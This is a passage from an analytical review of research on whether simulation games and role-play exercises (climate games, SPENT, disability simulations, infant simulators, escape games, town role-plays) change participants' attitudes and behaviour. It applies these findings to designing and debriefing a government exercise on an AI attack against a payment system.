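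An official who learned which body can close the payment system might therefore still know it a month later. Her opinions could be less stable, because she will hear other people's arguments in the meantime, while the law is likely to stay the same.

Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tested videos rather than a game in a survey experiment with 2,688 Americans. The videos corrected mistaken ideas about what other people think or do about climate change, explained a carbon tax that returns its revenue equally to everyone, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the increase faded away after several months.

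A three-hour workshop may well make a deeper impression than a video, but a six-week follow-up is too short to show that, because an effect that fades over several months could still be visible then. Results in the smoking studies also changed unexpectedly between three months and a year.

### From opinion to action

Health researchers have measured the gap between players' learning and their behavior more often than climate researchers have. DeSmet, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues (2014) combined 54 studies in *A meta-analysis of serious digital games for healthy lifestyle promotion* and found that the games had the largest effects on learning, smaller effects on behavior and the smallest effects on health.

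| Outcome | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Influences on behaviour, especially knowledge | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| Healthy behaviour | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Clinical results | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

In the longer term, the effects lasted for every outcome except behaviour. This is odd, because a game can hardly keep improving people's health after they have returned to their old habits. Perhaps the studies that tracked clinical results differed from those that tracked behaviour. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that changes in behaviour last, but not proof that they don't.

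The review *The Influence of Serious Games in the Promotion of Healthy Diet* includes a study of 82 children aged 9 to 12. Some played a game about nutrition, exercise and stress in two 45-minute sessions, and the others received a brochure. The players knew more afterwards and still knew it two weeks later, but they did not exercise more.

Games can change behaviour while people keep playing them. *Impact of Serious Games on Body Composition, Physical Activity, and Dietary Change* pooled ten studies with 914 participants and found that games increased children's physical activity by 0.61 standard deviations. The interval was wide, from 0.04 to 1.19, and results varied a great deal between studies. These programmes ran for four to 28 weeks, so the children had repeated reminders and chances to practise, which an AI exercise lasting one afternoon does not offer. The review *Serious games and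 eating behaviors*, which covers research from 2018 to 2022, found only three studies of adults, and most of the studies it examined included no long-term evaluation.

The French trial is the best test of whether a climate simulation leads to action, and the result was disappointing. Bradley and colleagues invited students to enter a draw for €100, and 83% did. Entrants chose how much of the prize they would give to Réseau Action Climat, a French climate campaign group, if they won. The control group pledged an average of €32, and students who had just finished the workshop pledged €2.55 less (*p* = 0.10).

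That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the workshop made students less generous. But the 95% interval runs from about €5.60 less to €0.50 more, so a large increase is very unlikely.

Supporters of the workshop could argue, largely correctly, that a donation is a poor test of policy support. A student may want the government to tax beef but choose not to donate to a campaign group because she distrusts it or needs the money more than it does.

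In their trial, Bradley and colleagues randomly varied the description of Réseau Action Climat. Students pledged €3.20 less when the description emphasised the group's work on reducing beef consumption than when it was general (*p* = 0.08), and €1.37 less when it emphasised reducing air travel (*p* = 0.50). Neither difference is conclusive, but students may have been reacting to the group and its methods as well as to the policies.

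Bradley and colleagues also suggest that students may have thought they had little chance of winning. If one entrant in 1,500 won, pledging €32 would cost about two cents on average. A pledge that cheap is more like another survey answer than an action, so even a large increase in pledges wouldn't have shown that students would make a real sacrifice.

The result still deserves some weight because, before the trial, Bradley and colleagues chose the donation as their measure of behaviour and predicted that the workshop would increase it. The objection to this measure would be more persuasive if someone had raised it before the prediction failed. However, the result mainly shows that the workshop didn't make students more willing to fund campaigners. It is weak evidence of how they would vote on a beef tax. A petition to their own university for a meat-free canteen would have been a closer match,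 because a supporter of that policy would naturally sign it.

The draw also happened to measure follow-through. To be eligible to win €100, students had to complete the second survey six weeks later. About 1,530 entered the draw, but only 330 students completed that survey, so at least 78% of entrants did not complete it.

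## Backfire, discouragement and the part played by debriefing

The French students pledged slightly less to climate campaigners, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger and more certain shortfall would have been a backfire.

### Four disappointing results

Suppose the organisers of the payments exercise want officials to take AI emergencies more seriously and to prepare for them. They could be disappointed in at least four ways:

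- Backfire: the officials end up thinking an emergency is less likely than they would have thought if they hadn't played.
- No effect: they think roughly what they would have thought anyway.
- Discouragement: they believe in the danger, but conclude that nothing they do will help.
- An unwanted lesson: they take the danger seriously and start preparing, but they also pick up a belief about something else, such as that a single minister should make all the decisions.

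Testing for backfire requires a control group to show what people would have thought without the exercise. If a real attack raises the waiting list's average estimate from 30% to 35% while the players' average stays at 30%, the exercise may have backfired by five points. A fall in the players' scores doesn't prove backfire by itself, since regression to the mean could cause it, as it probably did among World Climate's most hopeful players.

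To show that an exercise had no effect, the organisers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect worth having, not just a non-significant result.

Discouragement is easy to miss because it looks like success in a survey about risk. The reason to prepare for an emergency is roughly proportional to the chance of the emergency multiplied by the share of the harm that preparation would prevent. An official who starts out believing that the chance is 10% and that preparation would prevent half the harm has a product of 5%. If the exercise raises her estimate of the chance to 25% but convinces her that preparation would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the product falls to 2.5%, so she has half as much reason to prepare even though she thinks an emergency is more likely.

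Few studies measure both urgency and hope. World Climate players reported more urgency and a little more hope, but they answered just after a debriefing meant to encourage them. Some participants in town role-plays came away less confident.

### Why research on corrections doesn't settle the question

The best-known research on backfire concerns factual corrections. For *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some of the articles included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than those who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and so strengthen their original belief.

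Later researchers had trouble replicating the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose politically divisive issues, where backfire should have been most likely, and found none. An organiser therefore has little reason to fear that correcting officials' mistaken beliefs about AI in a briefing will strengthen those beliefs.

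Nyhan and Reifler's explanation requires people to reject what they read, but an exercise can also go wrong when participants accept what they experience. A sighted student who spends half an hour bumping into walls in a blindfold learns something true about the first half-hour without sight. If she concludes that blind people can't get around by themselves, she has drawn the wrong lesson from a vivid experience. Wood and Porter's results suggest that people don't usually resist evidence, so participants may also accept evidence that was invented for an exercise.

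### Being poor for eleven minutes

SPENT is a free online game in which the player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 to last 30 days. The player finds a job and somewhere to live, then faces a series of choices, such as whether to repair the car or take the bus and risk losing the job for being late. An advertising agency designed SPENT in 2011 to increase sympathy for poor people, and players completed over a million games within the year.

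In *Playing below the poverty line*, Roussos and Dovidio (2016) suspected that the poverty game SPENT might backfire. Because the game rewards good decisions, players might conclude that poor people could escape poverty by making better ones. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 227 American adults to play SPENT, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play an unrelated game about natural disasters. The table shows how each SPENT group differed from the people who played the disaster game, with 95% intervals in brackets.

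| Outcome | Played SPENT | Watched SPENT |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards poor people (1 to 50) | 1.9 (−1.0 to 4.9) | 4.0 (0.7 to 7.4) |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 0.26 (−0.06 to 0.58) | 0.55 (0.18 to 0.91) |
| Belief that poverty is controllable (1 to 6) | −0.20 (−0.45 to 0.06) | −0.35 (−0.64 to −0.06) |
| Sympathetic feelings (1 to 5) | 0.49 (0.18 to 0.80) | 1.01 (0.65 to 1.36) |

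Roussos and Dovidio's experiment doesn't show that playing SPENT backfired, nor does it establish that playing had no effect. They conclude that playing the game didn't influence attitudes while watching it improved them, but their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. Every estimate for the players is in the direction the designers wanted, at about half the size of the estimate for the watchers. The players' gain in warmth is about 0.20 standard deviations, slightly more than the gain in the French workshop, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. Players and watchers differed in warmth by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

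The claim of backfire comes from a second experiment with 47 undergraduates. At least a week before they played, the students answered questions about meritocracy, the belief that people succeed through talent and effort. Half then played SPENT and the others played a game about recycling in Cairo. Among students with little belief in meritocracy, those who played SPENT felt 1.48 points less warmth towards poor people on an 11-point scale (*p* = 0.013). They were also more likely to blame poor people for being poor. Students with a strong belief in meritocracy showed no significant change.

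This result would matter to the organisers of AI exercises, because it affected the people who were already most sympathetic. But it is fragile. A drop of 1.48 points is over 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for eleven minutes at a computer, and small experiments reach statistical significance only when they happen to produce large estimates. The meritocracy questions also had low internal consistency, with a reliability of 0.57 where researchers usually want at least 0.70. And in the larger experiment, players became slightly less inclined to think poverty controllable, if they changed at all.

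Other experiments with SPENT have had more favourable results. According to *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020), a team including Wiwad and Aknin invited about 600 students to a laboratory, where one of two groups played the game. The players saw poverty more as a result of circumstances and were less supportive of economic inequality, even five months later. *Experiencing Poverty in an Online Simulation* reports mixed results. Players supported policies to help poor people more than a control group did and gave marginally more to charity, but they were less likely to sign a petition for a higher minimum wage. Perhaps some players felt that they had already done enough by playing or donating. The same exercise can succeed on one outcome and backfire on another, and a survey of attitudes alone would have missed the effect on petition signing.

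Like an AI crisis exercise, SPENT puts people under pressure to choose between bad options and then shows them the consequences. Players in both might overestimate how much depends on good decisions. In the first experiment, SPENT players felt more control over events than watchers did (3.4 versus 2.5 on a six-point scale). But SPENT players have no colleagues to argue with, and neither experiment included a guided discussion where they could ask how realistic their choices had been.

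### Blindfolds and wheelchairs

Schools and employers often use disability simulations, in which people briefly wear a blindfold or sit in a wheelchair to learn what a disability is like. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven warn in *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (2015) that these exercises "can backfire". In *The Perils of Playing Blind*, Silverman describes the two experiments behind that warning. Some college students, chosen at random, spent about 30 minutes in a blindfold pouring water, sorting coins and finding their way around a building. The control students did the same tasks without a blindfold, watched videos of the simulation or heard a description of it. Most game studies lack such informative controls.

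Afterwards, all the students judged how well an average blind person could do various jobs, live independently and walk around a city centre. The blindfolded students gave lower ratings than the controls in both experiments (*d* = 0.55 and 0.38). Across both experiments, 52% of the blindfolded students thought an average blind person was less able than a sighted person to live alone, compared with 32% of the controls. The blindfolded students also thought they would take longer to adjust to blindness themselves. Some said "thank God I'm not blind" as they took the blindfold off.

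This is better evidence of harm than the SPENT experiment, because the researchers assigned students at random and found the same result twice in larger samples. But the students answered straight afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the lower opinion lasted. They also don't measure how accurate either group's ratings were. Silverman argues that blindfolds mislead because they imitate the shock of losing one's sight, while blind people have had years to learn how to manage without it.

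The same kind of exercise can increase sympathy. In a 1972 experiment by Clore and Jeffery that Silverman reviews, students assigned by a coin toss to spend 25 minutes in a wheelchair felt more empathy for people with physical disabilities than students who walked. Four months later, they were still more likely to volunteer to help a disabled person. Whether a disability simulation has backfired therefore depends on its aim. Organisers who wanted sympathy may well have got it, even though participants also learned an unwanted lesson about what disabled people can do.

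*Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) reported similarly mixed results from two before-and-after experiments with 60 and 50 undergraduates. Participants felt warmer towards disabled people after the simulations, but also more helpless, confused and embarrassed. In the second experiment, they also pitied disabled people more, felt less comfortable about meeting them and were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility. Neither experiment had a comparison group that did no simulation, so both provide weaker evidence than the blindfold experiments.

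Disability simulations do not reliably cause harm either. Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, found only 12 studies to combine. Evidence they call equivocal had already led to a long argument over whether to abandon the exercises. Silverman cites a 2007 review in which most of the few rigorous studies found no effect.

A crisis exercise, like wearing a blindfold, puts untrained people into the worst moments of something unfamiliar. Officials who flounder for three hours may decide that no government could cope, just as the students decided that blind people couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because blindness lasts for years and an attack on the payment system might be over in days, so the first frantic hours are a much larger part of a real attack. However, a government with trained staff and a tested backup would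 handle those hours differently from twenty officials who had only just learned of the problem.

Simulations that teach participants to cope with a disability may leave them less pessimistic about it. In *Disability Simulations* (2017), Silverman describes an exercise in which trainee therapists learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand, using special tools. She and her colleagues made the tasks easy enough for beginners to finish. Afterwards, the trainees thought that people with these disabilities felt happier and healthier than they had previously assumed. The study only compared the trainees' views before and after the exercise, and they could probably guess which answers their teachers preferred, but the result suggests that the blindfolded students' pessimism came from failing at the tasks without help.

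### A weekend with a simulated baby

The most alarming result comes from Perth, Australia, where schools lent teenage girls a doll programmed to cry, feed and sleep like a six-week-old baby, in the hope that a weekend of broken sleep would persuade them to put off having children. Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy* (2016), randomly assigned 57 schools to run the programme or keep to their normal health lessons. They used hospital and abortion clinic records to follow 2,834 girls, aged 13 to 15 at the start, until they turned 20.

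| Outcome by age 20 | Programme (1,267 girls) | Normal lessons (1,567 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one birth | 8% | 4% |
| An abortion as the first pregnancy event | 9% | 6% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Brinkman and colleagues estimated that girls in the programme were 36% more likely to become pregnant (95% interval 10% to 67%). On its face, the programme backfired on the outcome it was meant to change, which was measured from medical records instead of a questionnaire.

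Earlier surveys had given no sign of it. *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* (Brinkman et al., 2010) describes a 1997 pilot with 300 teenagers. When surveyed one week and three months later, the participants were enthusiastic, remembered the programme well and leaned towards delaying pregnancy. Participants in an AI exercise could easily give equally encouraging answers.

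The girls also had a debriefing. School nurses ran four 40-minute sessions for groups of four or five and showed them a film of teenage mothers talking about their lives. On the Monday morning after the weekend with the doll, the nurse met the girls again and went through a printed record of how each had looked after her "baby". If the programme did cause extra pregnancies, the structured discussion didn't prevent them.

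Whether it did is less certain than the design suggests. Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that the researchers recruited the girls after assigning the schools. Girls knew whether they were signing up for a doll or only for a study, and 58% of those approached in the programme schools took part, against 45% in the others. At the start, the two groups differed significantly on six of ten characteristics. For example, girls in the control group were more likely to come from well-off families and to live with both parents, and less likely to have been responsible for looking after a baby.

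Before adjustment, 17% of the programme girls and 11% of the control girls had a recorded pregnancy, a difference of about 55%. Allowing for the measured differences reduced that to 36%, and allowing for unmeasured ones might reduce it further. The missing girls could in principle account for all of it. Suppose the girls who declined had the reverse pattern, with a pregnancy rate of 11% in the programme schools and 17% in the control schools. Then the rate among all the girls approached would be

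$$0.58 \times 17 + 0.42 \times 11 \approx 14\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45 \times 11 + 0.55 \times 17 \approx 14\%$$

If the girls who declined had fitted this pattern, the schools would have had equal pregnancy rates and the programme would have had no effect, but nobody knows whether they did. The trial is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't reduce pregnancies much, and weaker evidence that it increased them.

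If the backfire was real, we can only guess at its cause. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, repeats two explanations suggested by earlier studies: some girls thought a real baby would be easier than the doll, and others enjoyed the attention. Similar reactions are possible in a crisis exercise. Officials might find the scenario so exaggerated that they think a real attack would be easier, or they might enjoy making decisions for the whole country. But the Perth programme tried to influence teenagers' private choices over several years, so we can't use the size of its effect, even if correct, to predict what would happen in a ministry.

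### Escape games with and without a debriefing

None of these studies compared sessions with and without a debriefing. Simon and Budke tried to make this comparison in a 2026 preprint, *How playing and debriefing/reflecting on two escape games influenced students’ perceptions*. They had 172 secondary school students in Germany, Italy and Spain play one of two escape games, in which players solve puzzles against the clock. In both games, players helped a mayor choose climate measures for a city whose residents, companies and interest groups disagreed. One was a paper game for small teams, and the other a digital game that students played alone.

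The researchers hoped to teach students how cities make decisions and to strengthen their support for democracy. They surveyed everyone before the game. 116 students answered the second survey after a debriefing, and 56 answered it straight after playing. The percentages in the table are for both groups combined. The effect size *r* is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of students, and a larger value means more students moved in the same direction.

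| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change with debriefing | Change without debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is bad to involve many people, because this leads to conflict | 16% | 31% | *r* = 0.23, *p* = 0.015 | *r* = 0.46, *p* = 0.001 |
| It is better if one person, such as the mayor, decides alone | 19% | 31% | Not significant | *r* = 0.53, *p* < 0.001 |

Most students still supported democratic decisions. But agreement that too many people were involved rose in both groups, and agreement that the mayor should decide alone rose significantly only among students who hadn't had the debriefing. Those students also agreed less with one of the statements supporting democracy (*p* = 0.035). Simon and Budke suggest that the number of competing interests overwhelmed the students and that the debriefing helped them make sense of the experience.

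The comparison is weaker than it looks because Simon and Budke tested each group separately. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the groups differ, any more than a significant result for SPENT's watchers shows that watching is better than playing. The relevant test compares the two changes. A rough version is possible using the published figures. If debriefing made no difference, the gap between the two values of *r* for the first statement would have a standard error of about

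$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{49} + \frac{1}{110}} \approx 0.17$$

where 49 and 110 are the numbers of students implied by the test results. The actual gap is 0.23, or about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The mayor result is stronger. Simon and Budke don't give an *r* for the debriefed students, but it must have been below about 0.2 to miss significance, so the gap is at least 0.33, or roughly 1.9 standard errors. That is borderline at worst.

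Even a clear difference between the groups might not be due to the debriefing, because Simon and Budke don't report assigning students to it at random. The debriefed group included all 21 German students but none of the 29 Spanish students. Country can't be the whole explanation, since the 27 Italians who played the digital game without a debriefing also moved significantly on both statements, and most of the debriefed students were Italians who had played the same game. Timing might also matter, because a debriefing lasts 45 to 90 minutes. Students who had just run out of time on a puzzle may have been more irritated by other people's opinions than they would have been an hour later, even without a discussion.

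The study also had no comparison group that didn't play the game, so it can't show that playing caused the rise in agreement with either statement. Agreement rose on six of the seven survey statements, including one that favoured putting everybody's proposals to a vote (from 56% to 64%). Some students may have become more willing to agree with statements in general. But agreement rose most on the two undemocratic statements, so this is unlikely to explain the whole increase there.

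If the games did cause the change, their design is a plausible reason. A mayor who could settle everything was central to the story, and both groups rated mayors as more important afterwards. Simon and Budke acknowledge that giving the mayor this much power misrepresents how cities work. The students may have learned from the games that many people argue and the mayor can end the argument.

### What a debriefing does

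Educators usually explain debriefing with a theory by David Kolb, in which people learn from an experience by reflecting on it, drawing a general idea from it and trying the idea out. A game provides only the experience. In the debriefing that Simon and Budke adapted from earlier work by Lux and Budke, there are four steps, each of which has an obvious equivalent for the payments exercise:

1. Players describe how they felt and reconstruct how the game worked. The officials go back over who knew what when the minister ordered the data centres offline.
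2. They compare the game with a real case, using authentic documents. The officials might read the report on an actual payments failure and note where their scenario differed.
3. They discuss what a game can and can't teach. Here the control team would explain which consequences it based on evidence and which it made up.
4. They consider their own conduct and what they could do in real life. An official might ask why she stopped listening to the engineers, and who in her ministry would need to approve a backup plan.

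The second and third steps are most likely to prevent an unwanted lesson, because players use them to check their conclusions against something outside the game. A facilitator who only asks how everyone felt and what they will do next may reinforce that lesson.

The best evidence for debriefing concerns performance. Simon and Budke cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, which found that teams and individuals who discussed a task afterwards later performed about two-thirds of a standard deviation better than those who didn't. That is a good reason to debrief a crisis team that wants to respond faster next time, but it doesn't show that debriefing would make the team's beliefs about AI more accurate.

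There is little evidence on how debriefing affects beliefs and attitudes. Ma and Mak found no significant link between how wheelchair and other mobility simulations were debriefed and how well they reduced stereotypes. With only 12 studies, they could have missed a real benefit, and the programmes differed in many other ways. *Transforming Transformative Disability Experiential Learning* describes a debriefing in which students understood that designers had needlessly built places for able-bodied people only, but notes that many scholars doubt whether such positive findings are complete. Czauderna's 2026 review of ten climate policy games, *Exploring the Potential of Digital Games for Climate Education*, recommends debriefing and calls for studies of how it affects what players learn. The recommendation is sensible, since a discussion takes little effort and can expose a misunderstanding,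 but it rests mostly on theory and teachers' experience.

An organiser running many sessions could test debriefing without depriving anyone of it. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, players would fill in the survey after the debriefing. In the others, they would take a break of the same length, fill in the survey, and then have the debriefing. The break controls for tempers cooling by themselves. Demand effects would remain a problem, because players who have just heard the facilitator explain for an hour why ministers shouldn't decide alone would know which answer she wants.

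### Emergency powers and the futility of preparing

The escape games suggest a specific worry about AI crisis exercises. Organisers often give players too little time, conflicting interests and one person with the authority to act. After two hours of argument, players could naturally conclude that consultation takes too long in a crisis and that a minister should be able to shut down data centres without asking anyone. Some may have good reasons for thinking so, but the organisers set the time limit, and consultation would have looked wise in a scenario where the first diagnosis of the attack turned out to be wrong.

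The control team's ruling on whether the shutdown works could influence players just as much. Where experts disagree, the team could let the shutdown succeed in some sessions and do harm in others, or stop the game after the decision and describe both outcomes to the same players.

Exercises can easily misrepresent the value of preparation, because their scenarios need a crisis. An attack that the existing backup system defeated in the first ten minutes would leave players with little to do, so the scenario writer invents one that gets past it. Players then watch every safeguard fail and may conclude that safeguards are useless, even though the writer designed the scenario to defeat them. World Climate's facilitators can avoid a similar problem by continuing until the model shows 2°C. The payments exercise could similarly replay its first hour with a tested backup and trained staff in place.

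A replay carries the opposite risk. If the control team lets the backup work perfectly, officials may come to believe that buying one would solve the problem, much as SPENT could persuade players that careful budgeting solves poverty. The team could reduce that risk by basing the backup's failure rate on the record of real outages.

Organisers will notice these lessons only if they ask players about them. Two extra questions before and after the exercise would be enough: who should be able to order a shutdown, and how much of the harm a tested backup would prevent. Organisers should ask the first question even if they have no view on emergency powers themselves, because the exercise may have led players to form one.

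## Officials, planners and executives as participants

The escape-game players were schoolchildren, and most participants in the other studies were students or volunteers with no authority over the problem in the game. Serving officials could be harder to influence because they know the subject and have public positions to defend, but those who do change their minds can act on their new views. A few research teams have run simulations with people in such positions, mostly on climate policy.

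### Four New England towns

Between 2012 and 2014, the New England Climate Adaptation Project ran role-play simulations in Wells, Dover, Barnstable and Cranston, coastal communities in four states. Officials and residents played together. Rumore reports 555 participants in her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Role-play simulations*, and she and her colleagues collected questionnaires before and after the game from 510 of them, or about 92%. Missing answers are therefore a much smaller problem than in the World Climate evaluation, which could use only 42%. The researchers also interviewed 140 participants four to six weeks later. The study had no control group.

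Stein (2014), in *Case Study*, describes the version for Dover, New Hampshire, a city of about 30,000 people. The players ran an invented city called Northam, which had Dover's geography and its underfunded storm drains, in roles such as city engineer, planning director, conservation chair and property developer. They had an hour, with a facilitator's help, to agree on which climate projections engineers should use when designing drains, how much rainwater developers should have to manage on their own land, and when any new rules should start. This was close to a live dispute in Dover, where the City Council had voted in 2011 against creating a new body to manage stormwater.

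Complete surveys came from 115 people in Dover.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about the effects of climate change on Dover | 27% | 39% |
| Climate risks will be significant or very significant in the city's planning | 13% | 25% |
| Climate risks should be at least somewhat significant in the city's planning | 96% | 97% |
| The most urgent step is to change everyday planning decisions | 84% | 84% |

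Each 12-point rise represents about 14 people. If concern follows a bell curve with the same spread before and after, a rise from 27% to 39% means an average shift of about 0.33 standard deviations, close to the 0.38 for urgency in World Climate. The last two answers barely changed, probably because most people already agreed with them when they arrived.

Across the four towns, concern about local risks, support for local action and confidence in the town all rose significantly (*p* < 0.05). That doesn't show how large the changes were. If a person's two answers correlate at 0.67, as they did for urgency in World Climate, the smallest significant change with 510 people is roughly

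$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.67)}{510}} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, which nobody would notice. The rise in concern in Dover was clearly bigger than that, but a significant result from the whole project could be quite small.

The participants weren't typical residents either. Before the game, 88% of those in Dover were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, compared with 64% in a telephone poll of the city. Participants were also more than twice as likely as poll respondents to call themselves liberal. Stein replies, reasonably, that people who volunteer for a workshop may be the same people who try to influence the council.

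Rumore found the largest effect among people who were somewhat concerned beforehand, and concluded that role-play may work best on the "undecided middle". But in Dover, only 12% of participants started out less than somewhat concerned. The somewhat concerned were therefore among the least concerned participants there, so regression to the mean could also explain the larger effect.

### Confidence and consensus

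Average confidence rose, but participants who had arrived very confident that their town could adapt became modestly less so. Regression to the mean would account for some of that fall, but these players said the game had made them realise how hard adaptation would be. Their explanation may well be right. In Dover, about a sixth of the groups failed to agree within the hour, and more than a quarter of the people interviewed said the game had shown how difficult it is to reconcile so many interests. Officials who stop assuming that their town will cope have arguably learned more than those who gain confidence.

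How much confidence rose depends on how the researchers asked. When they asked Dover participants whether the exercise had changed their confidence in the city, 42% said it had gone up and 5% said it had gone down. But when they asked participants before and after the game how confident they were, the rise was significant only at the 90% level, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Similarly, 81% of World Climate participants said the game had motivated them, but their intention to act rose only slightly.

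The game may not have caused the rise. The mayor and several councillors came to Dover's first workshop, and one participant was impressed to find herself "sitting across from the mayor and half the City Council". Others said they were reassured simply that the city had joined the project. A public meeting with the same people might have produced the same rise, and Stein acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the effect came from the role-play.

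After the game, 72% of participants across the four towns supported using the consensus-building method they had just practised to make real decisions about adaptation. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it shows that participants favoured the method but not whether the game changed their views. In Dover, the question also offered three versions of "yes" (one of them for people who didn't expect this to happen soon) and only one "no".

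After the game, Dover participants also assigned less responsibility for adaptation to the state and national governments and more to local businesses. Stein suggests this may be because nobody in the game played a state or national official. A crisis exercise in which everyone plays a minister could likewise persuade players that companies have little to contribute.

### What the towns did next

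Rumore and colleagues report that all four communities began using the project's climate projections when they updated their planning and zoning rules. Many also applied for federal or other funding to study their weak points in more detail. An official in Cranston said the project had got officials "talking about adaptation planning as a normal part of their duties".

Organisers of crisis exercises most want this outcome, and few other studies of role-play simulations report anything like it. Rumore and colleagues reasonably credit the whole project rather than just the game. Before anyone played, climate scientists had produced projections for each town, and the project's staff had turned them into a risk assessment and interviewed local leaders. The towns then put those projections into their plans, which they could have done without a role-play.

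The towns were also unusually willing to take part. Dover had already begun to think about climate risks, and its planning department had offered time and resources before the project started. To measure the game's own effect, researchers would need to provide projections and conduct interviews in, say, twenty towns and run the game in ten of them, chosen at random. Rumore wrote in the EDR Blog post *Using serious games to help communities make progress on serious problems* (2016) that the project's long-term effects "remain to be seen".

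### Highway planners in three port cities

The same research team ran a second project with 76 transport planners, decision-makers and other stakeholders in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston. In the game, they had to decide whether to change the plans for a new highway without knowing how severe the climate risks would be. The researchers surveyed the players before and after, filmed the sessions and interviewed people over the following days.

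On average, players came to see uncertainty as a bigger obstacle to planning and put more weight on involving other organisations. Their average confidence that they and their counterparts could adapt also rose, although it fell for some players and didn't change for many. All these average changes were statistically significant, but again there was no control group.

The interviews suggest that these professionals learned mostly about one another. One said he hadn't thought uncertainty was much of a problem because he had considered it only from his own point of view. After meeting people with other priorities, he saw how their uncertainties added to his. Several were surprised that the main obstacles were institutional, not scientific.

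Some differences between the cities remained after the game. Players everywhere thought broad involvement was important. But many in Singapore were wary of extending it far beyond the government, while players in Boston praised the role non-governmental groups already had there.

### A European exercise with little sign of learning

A study of policymakers and experts in Europe had a much less encouraging result. Haug, Huitema and Wenzler (2011), in *Learning through games?*, evaluated a policy exercise on burden sharing, or how to divide the work of cutting emissions in future European climate policy. They looked for cognitive learning (what people know and how they think things connect), relational learning (how they see and deal with one another) and normative learning (what they value or aim for). They found "limited evidence for learning", mostly cognitive or relational.

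One of their tools was the concept map, a diagram of the ideas a person associates with a subject and the links between them. Each participant made one before the exercise and another after. In the payments exercise, an official's first map might link an AI attack to banks and banks to shoppers. If her second map also linked the banks to hospitals and to the supply of cash, she would have learned something about how the crisis spreads.

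Expertise could explain why these participants seemed to learn less than the New Englanders. People who work on European climate policy already know the arguments about burden sharing, whereas many Dover residents had never connected the climate with storm drains. The highway planners were also professionals and did report learning, but their expertise was in transport. The game also introduced them to other organisations' priorities, which a specialist may well not know.

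A concept map should be less open to demand effects than a survey that asks participants how concerned they are about climate change, because it gives much less of a hint about what is being studied. However, it will miss some real changes. A participant who becomes far more worried about the same chain of events might draw the same map before and after the simulation.

Small samples can also hide learning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a before-and-after survey of *N* people whose two answers correlate at 0.67, the change has to be at least

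$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.67)}{N}}$$

standard deviations. That is 0.10 for the 510 New Englanders, 0.26 for the 76 planners and 0.51 for a group of twenty. Exercises for senior policymakers tend to be small, so a real but modest effect could easily escape notice.

Measurement seems the best of the three explanations, because in Dover two ways of asking the same people about their confidence gave quite different impressions. But the evidence is limited, and expertise could matter just as much. Researchers could separate the effects of measurement and expertise by giving officials both a questionnaire and a concept map, and comparing specialists with newcomers in the same room.

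### Civil servants in the research literature

Kleiman, Meijer and Janssen (2020) found no studies of civil servants in the main review of the subject, *A systematic literature review on the use of games for attitude change*. They searched three academic databases for work that mentioned serious games, attitude change and civil servants together, and got no results. When they dropped civil servants from the search, they found 483 documents and narrowed them down to 19 papers, none about civil servants, that covered 81 games.

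The gap is real, but Kleiman and colleagues' search makes it look wider than it is. They required the phrase "attitude change" and excluded pure simulations, while researchers who work with officials often call their exercises simulations or policy exercises and describe the result as learning. The search could easily have missed the work of Haug and Rumore for this reason.

They nevertheless think that general findings about games can apply to government. They argue that officials under pressure tend to fall back on routine, and that a game lets them try something unfamiliar safely. That is plausible, but a study of civil servants would need to test it. In any case, the 19 papers offer few general findings to apply, since they draw on 13 different theories and list 30 factors that might influence attitudes, with little agreement between them.

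### Executives and the En-ROADS model

Research on executives has a similar problem, because much of it was actually done with business students. The World Climate evaluation included executive MBA students, but its overall results average them with schoolchildren.

The Climate Action Simulation seems better suited to business people. Players lead industries and interest groups instead of countries, and they test policies such as a carbon price on En-ROADS, a computer model of the world's energy system and climate. The conventional energy delegation gets sweets to bargain with, and the climate activists get paper and markers to stage a protest.

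In *The Climate Action Simulation*, Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues (2020) evaluated five sessions with 344 participants, 173 of whom completed both surveys. None of the sessions was for serving executives. The closest group was 30 MBA students at MIT, and more than half of the completed surveys came from engineering undergraduates.

| Question | Before | After | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change (up to 4) | 3.06 | 3.27 | 0.28 |
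| Discouraged to empowered (up to 5) | 2.91 | 3.22 | 0.36 |
| Hopeless to hopeful (up to 5) | 3.03 | 3.15 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of political action (up to 4) | 2.32 | 2.55 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of cutting own carbon footprint (up to 4) | 3.18 | 3.23 | 0.07 |

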